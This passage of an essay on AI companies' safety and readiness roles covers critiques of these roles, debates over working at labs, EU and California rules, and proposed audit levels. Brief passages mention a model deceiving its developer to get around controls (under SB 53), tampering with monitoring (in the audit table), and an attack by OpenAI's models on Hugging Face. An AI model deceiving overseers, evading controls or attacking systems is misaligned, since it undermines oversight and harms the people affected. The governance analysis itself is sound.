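The studies of ethics staff are closest to readiness work in setting, since they describe people in similar companies who face the same launch dates and reorganisations. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for example, had three heads in under three years. But the interviews took place before AI companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks, and most concerned fairness in ordinary products. Some readiness staff now have what the earlier ethics staff wanted, a written requirement to test a model before release. They also tend to have skills that rival laboratories would pay well for, so a company has more reason to keep them happy.

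The bank studies are better at separating cause from coincidence, but banks are a looser comparison for AI companies. Banks had dealt with supervisors and capital requirements for decades, and their risk officers worked with losses that had happened many times. A bank's share price also gives some indication of its risk every day. There is no comparable daily measure of how close an AI company is to a catastrophe, and there are far fewer frontier AI companies than the 157 banks or 708 workplaces in these studies, so a similar statistical study of readiness officers is unlikely soon.

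The dangers NASA faced were more like those facing a frontier AI lab than those facing a bank. They were rare, technical and disputed among experts until it was too late. NASA's experience also shows that a safety office can have sincere, qualified staff in the right meetings and still fail to stop anything.

Licensing may be the hardest of these findings to apply to AI companies, because it concerns people outside the safety team. A test would have to show whether the engineers who train and release models check their own work less carefully once a readiness team exists. That would require records of what they did before and after the team was created, and no AI company has published any.

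## The argument that these positions serve prestige and gatekeeping

Without such records, people mostly argue about readiness posts from principle and from individual cases. Critics say that a post gives the company a reputation for care, that the title gives its holder standing, that insiders control what outsiders can study, and that criticising a company can keep someone from getting their next job. Each charge needs different evidence, and a reader can accept one without the rest.

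The charges also bear on whether anyone who fears advanced AI should work for the companies building it, a question that divided people in AI safety in the autumn of 2026.

### A reputation for care

In a post addressed to Anthropic's employees, Mikhail Samin argued that the company's public talk of safety attracts people who worry about AI, much as OpenAI's nonprofit structure once did. He wrote that Anthropic had meanwhile lobbied against regulation, including a proposal to make safety frameworks like its own mandatory. On this view, a safety role serves partly to attract recruits, some of whom end up making the models more capable.

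Career advisers may strengthen the effect. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* asked one adviser whether recommending jobs at AI companies gave the companies' brands a "halo effect", since readers trust the adviser to recommend work that does good.

To confirm the charge, someone would have to compare a company's job applications, fundraising and lobbying before and after it created a post, or find internal documents explaining why it did so. Nobody has published either, but there is good testimony about recruitment. OpenAI used the announcement of its Superalignment team to attract researchers. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, gave a fuller account than most recruits do, writing that he felt more comfortable going there than to some of its competitors because of Anthropic's attitude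 to safety. The evidence about regulators is much weaker. OpenAI had an AGI Readiness adviser when it opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, but nothing suggests that the post helped to defeat the bill.

Defenders can reply that a reputation for care changes a company by changing who works there. When Carlsmith took the job, he announced that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play an important part in this. A company that wanted only a good image would find such employees inconvenient. They also expect the company to be careful, and can say so publicly if it disappoints them.

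That reply depends on what happens after the careful people arrive. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), an article about staff who quit AI companies, reports that Anthropic invited religious thinkers to discuss the morality of its models but declined to explain how their views affected its decisions. One guest wondered whether the company was using them to gain religious credibility. The guests' advice may have been excellent and may even have been followed, but neither employees nor outside advisers can answer that suspicion if the company won't connect their advice to any decision.

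### The standing a title brings

Critics charge that governments, journalists and funders listen to people in these positions because of where they work. In their 2025 post *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Buteau and Bagiński wrote that some people who had joined AI companies to make AI safer would privately prefer a ban on AGI to the present race, and urged them to say so openly. Their case makes most sense if company researchers have unusual influence when they speak, in which case their silence has influence too. A legislator who meets only calm safety researchers from AI companies may conclude that the danger is under control.

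The ideal test would compare how people receive the same warning from the same person with and without the job. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic comes fairly close. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that his September 9 post went viral and that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. Far better-known scientists had been giving similar warnings for years, but Coxon could add that he had been helping to build the systems and had stopped.

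The case is hard to interpret because the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown within the same few days. It is also weak evidence about readiness titles. Coxon trained models and had no safety post, so the audience seems to have cared about his inside knowledge and that he had given up his job.

Not everyone needs a company post to get a hearing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who runs a nonprofit, briefed the UN Security Council on AI incidents in the autumn of 2026. According to his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave very similar speeches there.

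Most defenders accept that a title brings standing and argue that an adviser needs that standing to do the work. This is a sound defence only if the holder uses the standing to say things the company would rather not hear, and not just to repeat its positions. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks criticised the state of alignment research while working at Anthropic, but the harshest statements about OpenAI, including Jan Leike's posts and David Robinson's essay, came from people who had resigned. Holders of safety titles seem to be freest to criticise a company after they have left it.

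### Who decides which risks count

The gatekeeping charge is older than most of these positions. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people concerned with AI safety long discussed it privately, among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach, and often prioritized this over talking to the public. The article quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who thinks people with other grievances about AI may also believe in the catastrophic risks. A small group that sets the agenda may neglect harms its members don't expect to suffer.

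Access to models is a more concrete barrier. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some researchers feel their work is less relevant without that access. The article also describes AI safety as a field that has largely given up on peer review. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, explained that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

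Abandoning journals can help outsiders as well as insiders, because journals are gatekeepers themselves and anyone can post a paper online. But outside scientists lose a familiar way to challenge weak work, and legislators lose one sign of which findings have survived criticism. Legislators may then judge a paper by the company its authors work for.

A log of requests for model access would help test the gatekeeping charge, especially if it showed which applicants had criticised the company and which of them it refused. Outsiders have no such log, but they do know that companies make important choices alone. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers, and Anthropic made redactions to METR's work on automated research.

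However, METR got access and still harshly criticised Anthropic's Risk Report, which counts against the idea that companies admit only friendly reviewers. A narrower complaint still stands, that outsiders need a company's permission to do this work. Reviewers may choose their words carefully so that they are invited back, even if the company has never threatened them.

The gatekeeping complaint applies more to companies than to their readiness posts. Lawyers, security staff and executives control most of the access, and readiness staff may ask them to grant more, as Miles Brundage did when he helped to start OpenAI's outside testing programme. If a company abolished these posts, access would still be restricted, and fewer people might argue for widening it.

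Insiders usually answer that outsiders lack the information to help. Bengio concedes that staff at the leading companies have access to "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, agrees about the gap but argues for narrowing it. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He wanted more disclosure about the pace of progress, stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, and independent checks on whether companies meet adequate safety standards.

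Benton's argument is stronger. The information gap explains why outside advice is often too general to use, but the gap exists largely because companies choose what to disclose, so it doesn't justify excluding outsiders.

### Publication review

AI companies usually review their employees' research before publication. Some of this review is necessary. A paper on how to defeat the filters against biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and no company wants to give its training methods to rivals. But reviewers can use the same power to block a paper that would embarrass the company, and outsiders can't tell which reason they had.

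The effect on public knowledge can be large even if nobody falsifies anything and every published study is correct. Suppose a company's economists finish ten studies of AI and jobs, six reassuring and four alarming. If the company publishes the six immediately and holds the other four for another year of checks, the public will see only the reassuring ones that year.

Several cases show conflict over what people at AI companies may publish. Brundage found OpenAI's limits too tight even though he had helped write the policy, so a readiness adviser can be constrained by rules he helped set. Members of OpenAI's economics group reportedly resigned over what they saw as censorship, and Google wanted Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper. According to the Obsolete Newsletter, Altman reportedly tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board over an academic paper he considered too critical of the company's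 commitment to safety. Toner was a director, not an employee submitting work for approval, but staff who heard about it could have taken it as a warning against publishing criticism.

These cases do not show how often review suppresses a finding. To show that, a company would have to publish how many papers its staff submitted, how many it delayed, altered or refused, and on what grounds. It could do so without revealing anything dangerous.

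Review can also be lighter than Brundage's experience suggests. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that the company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but that he may otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps its communications staff informed of his plans. He still expected informal pressure, and said he would treat a serious loss of freedom to write as a strong reason to leave.

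This arrangement is good for a well-known writer, who has bargaining power, but a junior tester is less likely to get it. The employee also still needs the company's approval to discuss the job itself, the subject on which they know the most that outsiders don't.

### Careers that cross between companies and their critics

People in AI safety often move between AI companies and outside organizations. Carlsmith went from a funder to a company, and Benton went from a company to METR, which reviews that company's reports. OpenAI recruited two outsiders, Dean Ball for its staff and Paul Christiano for its parent's board.

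Critics think these moves discourage frankness. Someone who evaluates models for a nonprofit may hope to work at one of the companies in two years, perhaps for several times the pay. Knowing that the people who read their evaluations also make hiring decisions is enough to make that person less frank, even without a threat. A grant-maker whose former colleagues work at a company, or an official who expects to need a job after the next election, is in a similar position. Carlsmith lists this among the objections to his own move to Anthropic, since concentrating so many safety researchers there may make people less willing to speak out against the company. He accepted that his move would add to this concentration.

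*What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety community, describes a long reluctance to challenge powerful institutions, and in particular a lack of criticism of AGI companies until recently. People might have held back because they feared losing jobs or grants, but they might also have agreed with the companies or thought they could achieve more by talking to them privately. To tell these explanations apart, one could compare what the same people wrote before they applied to a company, while they worked there and after they left. Documented cases of a critic losing a job or a grant would be stronger evidence that criticism was risky.

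OpenAI's old exit agreements are the clearest evidence that speaking openly could cost employees money. The Obsolete Newsletter reports that the company had used them since at least 2019, and that the vested shares at stake often made up the vast majority of a leaver's pay. The agreements became public because one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and gave the details to a reporter at Vox. Defenders of the people in these posts can fairly point to Kokotajlo, who risked his own money to keep the right to speak. But if disclosure depends on people like him, only those who can afford the loss or are unusually stubborn will speak up.

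Some people who spoke frankly about the risks have continued their careers in AI. Anthropic hired Carlsmith, who thinks that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence now. Benton wrote, as he was moving to METR, that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. OpenAI's parent appointed Christiano, who is also openly worried.

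General warnings may carry little risk for an applicant, though. Benton notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so an applicant who agrees is not dissenting. Writing that a particular executive should not have released a particular model probably takes more nerve. Leike criticised OpenAI specifically and then got a job at Anthropic, but a rival has little reason to mind criticism of OpenAI. A better test would be a case where someone publicly criticised a company's specific decision and later got a job there.

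Banning such moves would make it harder for evaluators to hire people who know how training runs work and where a safety report is likely to be thin. Evaluators need that knowledge, and most people who have it have worked at a company.

### Whether careful people should join or leave

If the critics are right, someone who worries about AI should probably not take a readiness post. The argument over that conclusion intensified on October 31, 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). The essay uses SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the view that worried employees should quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities and no matter how much better their company is than its rivals, and that companies and countries should also stop unilaterally.

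Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but fears the world will not agree to one. In that case, under his Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted. If they were six months ahead of the nearest careless company, they would spend those months on alignment research, using AI on the brink of superintelligence, and release the result just before the competitor caught up. Plan C works only if the leading companies are careful and have good safety teams. He argues that telling members of those teams to quit would sacrifice the backup plan while doing little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

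Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, granted that the world needs a backup and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that quitting while raising the alarm plainly works, and that reasonable amounts of it would probably help even Plan C, though he is unsure. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that a company that says "we are careful, so we must get there first" is following a rule its rivals can adopt just as sincerely, and that if they all do, everyone races. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

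Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and then DeepMind, thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving describes a company that stops its capability research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if no other company pauses. Such a company would keep its safety team. Irving admits that under a conditional pause, executives would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do.

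Some of the dispute is about individual careers. Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the AI companies, arguing that their safety work there is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He has an interest in their leaving, because his nonprofit, LawZero, wants to hire them, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. That interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and LawZero gives people who leave another place to work.

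Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, gave the opposite advice. He argued that plenty of excellent engineers want these jobs, so if a worried candidate turns one down, the company will hire someone equally able who does not care about human extinction, and it will move just as fast. He added that an insider can resign later, preferably with colleagues, and that this will attract more attention than a refusal to apply. He recommended that anyone joining state their red lines publicly first.

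His argument works better for some posts than for others. If a company fills a testing job with either a worried candidate or an equally skilled but indifferent one, either will run the required tests and write up the results. The worried tester makes a difference only where the job leaves a choice, such as whether to run another test that might delay the launch, how bluntly to word the warning, or whether to resign. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve a model's release, has many such choices. An adviser whose memos executives may ignore has few, so the case for taking that post is weaker.

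Staying in order to resign at the right moment has risks too. Junior staff may never see the most alarming evidence. An employee can usually resign only once, so they always have a reason to wait for something worse. Halberstadt's advice about red lines therefore matters, because an employee without them can accept a little more each year and never notice.

Carlsmith argues for joining with less certainty than Halberstadt. He suspects, but isn't sure, that Anthropic does more good than harm, and thinks a job there can be worth doing either way. He wanted to see for himself how a company makes its decisions. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, notes collected by someone about to join a company's safety team, calls this benefit being "close to the action". Carlsmith also wrote that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race by itself, and wished he were more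 confident that it would. Plan C needs much the same confidence, because a careful company's lead is of little use if the company cannot stop at the critical moment.

Interviews with former staff suggest that such doubts are reasonable. 不懂经 relays complaints that leaders listened carefully, promised changes and then did nothing. Staff who have had that experience more than once will expect little from another meeting.

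OpenAI's record doesn't settle whether a company gets worse when careful people leave, because nobody knows what those people would have prevented. The Obsolete Newsletter cites a Fortune report that more than half of OpenAI's employees focused on AGI safety left within a few months in 2024. Two years later the company had its worst safety incident, but it also halted training and cancelled a model over safety concerns. Both sides can cite these events as support.

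In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a career guide informed by three surveys of experts, 80,000 Hours concludes that "it's complicated". It accepts that such a job may be the best option for some readers and extremely harmful in other cases, and it asks anyone who takes one to be willing to leave. Whether to take a job depends on what that particular post can change.

### Bad arguments on both sides

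The eight former employees in the interviews that 不懂经 summarises left for different reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to working with the military, and some thought they could study unemployment better elsewhere. Critics often treat each resignation as a judgment that the safety work was empty, but a resignation shows little about whether a post had influence unless the person leaving identifies a warning and what became of it.

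Defenders of these roles make a similar mistake when they cite publications. An alignment paper or a new framework shows that people did some work, as the Superalignment team's research did, but not that the company then changed what it built or released.

Anyone arguing about a post should also be able to say beforehand what would count against their view, because it is easy to interpret any outcome as support. If a company releases a risky model, a determined critic will say its safety team is powerless, and if the company cancels one, the critic will call it marketing. A determined defender will call the release a reasonable judgement and the cancellation a success for the safety team.

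People can misjudge whether a claim is true when they go by the speaker's sacrifice or self-interest. An adviser with valuable shares may be right that the safeguards are adequate. Someone who gave up a fortune to speak has shown sincerity, but can still be wrong about how dangerous the next model is. A speaker's incentives are a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but they don't show whether it is true.

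Buterin's objection can go wrong in a similar way. Any company can claim to be the careful one, so the claim alone is no evidence that it is, but some companies may still be more careful than others. Carlsmith argues that a judgement on a whole company doesn't settle the value of one job in it. Likewise, having a useful safety officer doesn't make a company safe.

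## What laws, codes and outside reviewers ask of safety roles

Governments and outside reviewers have started to define what makes a good safety role, so people can now judge one without relying on their opinion of its holder's motives. As of late 2026, the two most detailed legal texts are a European code of practice, which describes who should do what inside a company, and a California law, which leaves most of that to the company but requires it to publish its arrangements.

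### The European code

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

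One of the Code's ten safety commitments deals directly with safety posts. A signatory has to define responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company, and the Code describes an arrangement that counts as doing so:

- A board committee, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research and products manage the risks that their own work creates.
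- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that all this works.

Under the Code, the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible for" research or products. The best-known American arrangements don't fit that description well. Anthropic made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, and OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president who also handles research. Neither choice necessarily breaks the Code, because a company may organise itself differently or give the monitoring job to someone else.

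Signatories must also give people with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, though the Code sets no minimum. The Code's signs of a good risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. Retaliating against someone who gives the authorities well-founded information about these risks would be a bad sign.

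Most of the evidence goes to the EU's AI Office. Companies send it their full framework, including how they divide responsibility, and a report on each new model. At least once a year, they must also assess whether they have followed the framework and record any breaches. The public gets only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, with powers to demand information or recall a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The drafters doubted that the AI Office had enough people and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

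### Three lines of defence

The Code's division of work closely follows the "three lines of defence", a model that banks and other large companies have used for years. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied it to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the people who build and sell the models and are responsible for the resulting risks. The second advises and challenges them, and the third, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board.

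Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at hacking. The product manager, in the first line, adds a filter to block dangerous requests. The risk team, in the second, attacks the filter, finds that one dangerous request in twenty gets through, and advises a delay. Internal audit takes no part in the launch. A few months later, it picks ten launches, including this one, and checks whether the risk team ran the required tests, what the team advised, and who decided. It reports the results to the board without needing the chief executive's permission.

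Most readiness roles are in the second line. Anthropic's officer has a mixed role, because the officer helps decide on releases and also makes sure the company follows its policy, so somebody else needs to check the officer's decisions.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argued that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that auditors slow work down, that senior managers can co-opt them, and that they help only if they can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious at an AI company, because only a specialist is likely to notice that a test failed to draw out a model's full ability.

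Banks had mixed results with the "three lines of defence" model. In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The Commission found that the lines had become blurred and that staff who brought in revenue had higher status than those who checked them. An AI company that copied the whole structure could have the same problems.

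### California's Senate Bill 53

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heavier duties apply to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

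California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company must describe how it governs safety, but it doesn't have to appoint a safety officer or give one any power.

The publication rules still make a nominal safety role riskier for the company. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. So if the framework promises that an officer will approve every release, the company could face a penalty for skipping that step or lying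 about it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, generally covering only incidents that involve death or injury, or the kind of catastrophe that costs more than $1 billion. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without any reported injuries, so the attack would probably qualify only under that exception, and lawyers could argue over whether it did. The European Code is broader, since it requires a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of the company learning that its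 model was involved.

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was about $1 million every twenty minutes. A lawsuit might deter a company more than the fine, because the suit could make internal records public.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy while companies design their own safety practices. The paper recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state seems to be moving towards firmer rules. On November 18, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

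### Who may report a danger

SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many readiness staff fit this definition. An engineer who trains models and happens to find a danger may not, and would then have to rely on California's general law for employees who report violations. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards.

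A covered employee may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. The provision does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups, so it would not have covered the three researchers OpenAI dismissed if they did share information with such a group.

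The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Officers and directors get the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them.

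This gives a safety officer a legal way to reach the board, which matters most at a company where warnings go first to a research executive. But readiness teams are small, and if only three people could have written a warning, its author may not stay anonymous for long.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reviewed the evidence for the July edition and graded each company in each area.

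| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Only one of the governance grade's four indicators concerns the company's structure and mandate, so it isn't a grade for safety posts. The others cover whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. Meta's case shows why the last indicator is useful. Its written policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The reviewers consider how a company divides responsibility for risk under safety frameworks instead.

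The recommendations are more useful than the grades for judging a particular role. The institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It asks Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who can halt a release.

Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell exactly why Anthropic got a B. The reviewers relied on public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's cancelled model and Anthropic's pause in releases.

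### Frontier AI auditing

An auditor with access to internal records could check much of the information that goes into the index unverified. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former readiness adviser, and dozens of co-authors proposed a system for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. It would cover the whole company, because an auditor who examined only a well-protected public model would learn little about a riskier one that staff use internally.

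They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how far a reader can rely on the result. The cost figures are their own very rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What a reader can trust | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Standard tests of one system found no obvious danger | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
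| AAL-2 | Months | In the areas sampled, the company did what it said it did | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most corner-cutting and any major hidden training run would come to light | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The claims hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

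Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if serious investment began soon. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk assessment was probably closer to the first level than the second, because METR worked from the company's own internal report.

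The second level is the first that would reveal much about a safety post. Auditors would read release checklists, decision records and logs of problems staff raised with their superiors. They would interview people in several departments to compare written policy with practice. They would also see how the company allocated its computing power, so such an audit could have established whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the share it had promised.

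Companies usually pay their own auditors, a familiar weakness that the proposal shares. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between companies and auditors, and, from the third level, paying auditors from another source. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could gain work from the plan. Their experience is also a reason to take the plan's practical details seriously.

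### Overruled objections

None of these standards requires companies to disclose whether their leaders have ever overruled a safety officer. Under the European Code, companies must record key decisions about risk and show those records to the AI Office if it asks. An official might find an overruled objection there, but the Code does not specifically require companies to record dissent.

In California, a company breaks no rule by overruling an officer's objection if its own framework permits this, as OpenAI's does. The index's reviewers cannot read internal files. An auditor at the second level could find the objection in an escalation log, but SB 53 does not require such an audit, and the Code calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate". Even if an auditor found the objection, the published result might not mention it. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a sample conclusion that a company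 followed its "release gate". That would be true even if the chief executive heard the objection and lawfully launched anyway.

Companies could publish a yearly count of objections from safety staff, including the number leaders accepted and the number they overruled, without revealing technical secrets. A zero would be hard to interpret because it might mean that leaders always listened or that staff had stopped objecting. Interviews or anonymous surveys could help show which, but the Code does not require companies to publish the results.

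## Tests for a readiness position, applied to the cases

Companies need not disclose overruled objections, so anyone judging a readiness post has to rely on smaller signs. Nine tests cover most of them. The tests concern what the holder can do, how safely the holder can do it, and what has resulted. A post is empty if it changes nothing the company builds, tests or releases. An empty post can appear to pass any of the tests, so it helps to know what a false pass looks like.

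### Power, resources and information

The verbs in a company's safety framework or board committee charter show what decision rights a post carries. "Approve" is much stronger than "recommend", and a power to object is weaker if silence counts as consent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group mostly has powers to recommend, but it makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. This matters because a model outside the framework can skip the tests. A rule can also have the same effect as a veto. For example, Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI uses them internally.

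A post can carry a veto and still be empty if nobody expects the holder to use it, or if the company can replace a holder who does. Descriptions of the same power also vary. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the board's Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, "the authority to delay a release". O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025) quoted the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as saying that it could "do things like request delays". Kolter may have been speaking loosely, but the difference matters because an executive can turn down a request.

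Companies can easily promise money, staff or computing power, so the test of resources is how much arrived and when. Job advertisements and staff profiles show headcounts and vacancies. Outsiders can see almost nothing of a team's computing power unless former staff describe it, as people familiar with Superalignment did. It also matters who allocates the resources. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership does, so the people whose launch a test might delay also decide what resources the testing gets.

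Board committees also need resources. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Four part-time directors without staff would struggle to check a long technical report. A company can fake passing the resources test by counting ordinary product safety as readiness spending, or by generously funding work that could never delay anything, such as essays and conferences.

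The person in a readiness role should have access to unreleased models and information starting during training. This access should include failed tests and incident reports, and it should not depend on the goodwill of the team under review. Someone who first sees a model on the Friday before a Tuesday launch has too little time to use that access. System cards sometimes show which versions of a model the testers had, and outside evaluators often describe what they could not see.

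A board committee can receive a detailed briefing and still miss the main problem, because executives choose what goes into it. At OpenAI, leadership briefs the committee on major releases, though the company also promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams. The committee can demand more information, but its members first have to suspect that something is missing.

### Independence

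Job advertisements and reorganisation announcements usually show whom the holder of a readiness position reports to. Ideally, that person would lose little if a launch were delayed, but this is hard to arrange in a company whose staff own shares.

OpenAI's board committee comes closer to this than most posts but does not fully meet it. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. Kolter and Paul Christiano can observe meetings of the for-profit company's board but can't vote there. Yet the foundation holds a significant stake in the company, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety decisions would come before financial considerations, and the committee can cite that promise when the two conflict. Christiano also works at the American government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will stay out of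 OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That removes one conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with the evaluations.

A false pass on this test might be a right to go straight to the board that no holder has ever used.

Protection from dismissal depends on who can fire the holder, on what grounds, and whether anyone outside management must be told first. These terms are set in contracts and exit agreements, which outsiders mostly see through lawsuits and leaks. The staff who find the problems need protection too. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 later gave their account in a letter to the board committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They feared that staff could no longer tell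 what was allowed, and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so dealing with outsiders had been part of his job.

OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information by not following its procedures. Both accounts could be true if the written rules were stricter than everyday practice. Such a gap puts safety staff at risk, because a company can tolerate a practice for years and then enforce the rule against someone who has become inconvenient. A post can also seem safe because its holder is a founder whom nobody would fire, while the junior staff who bring the founder bad news have no protection.

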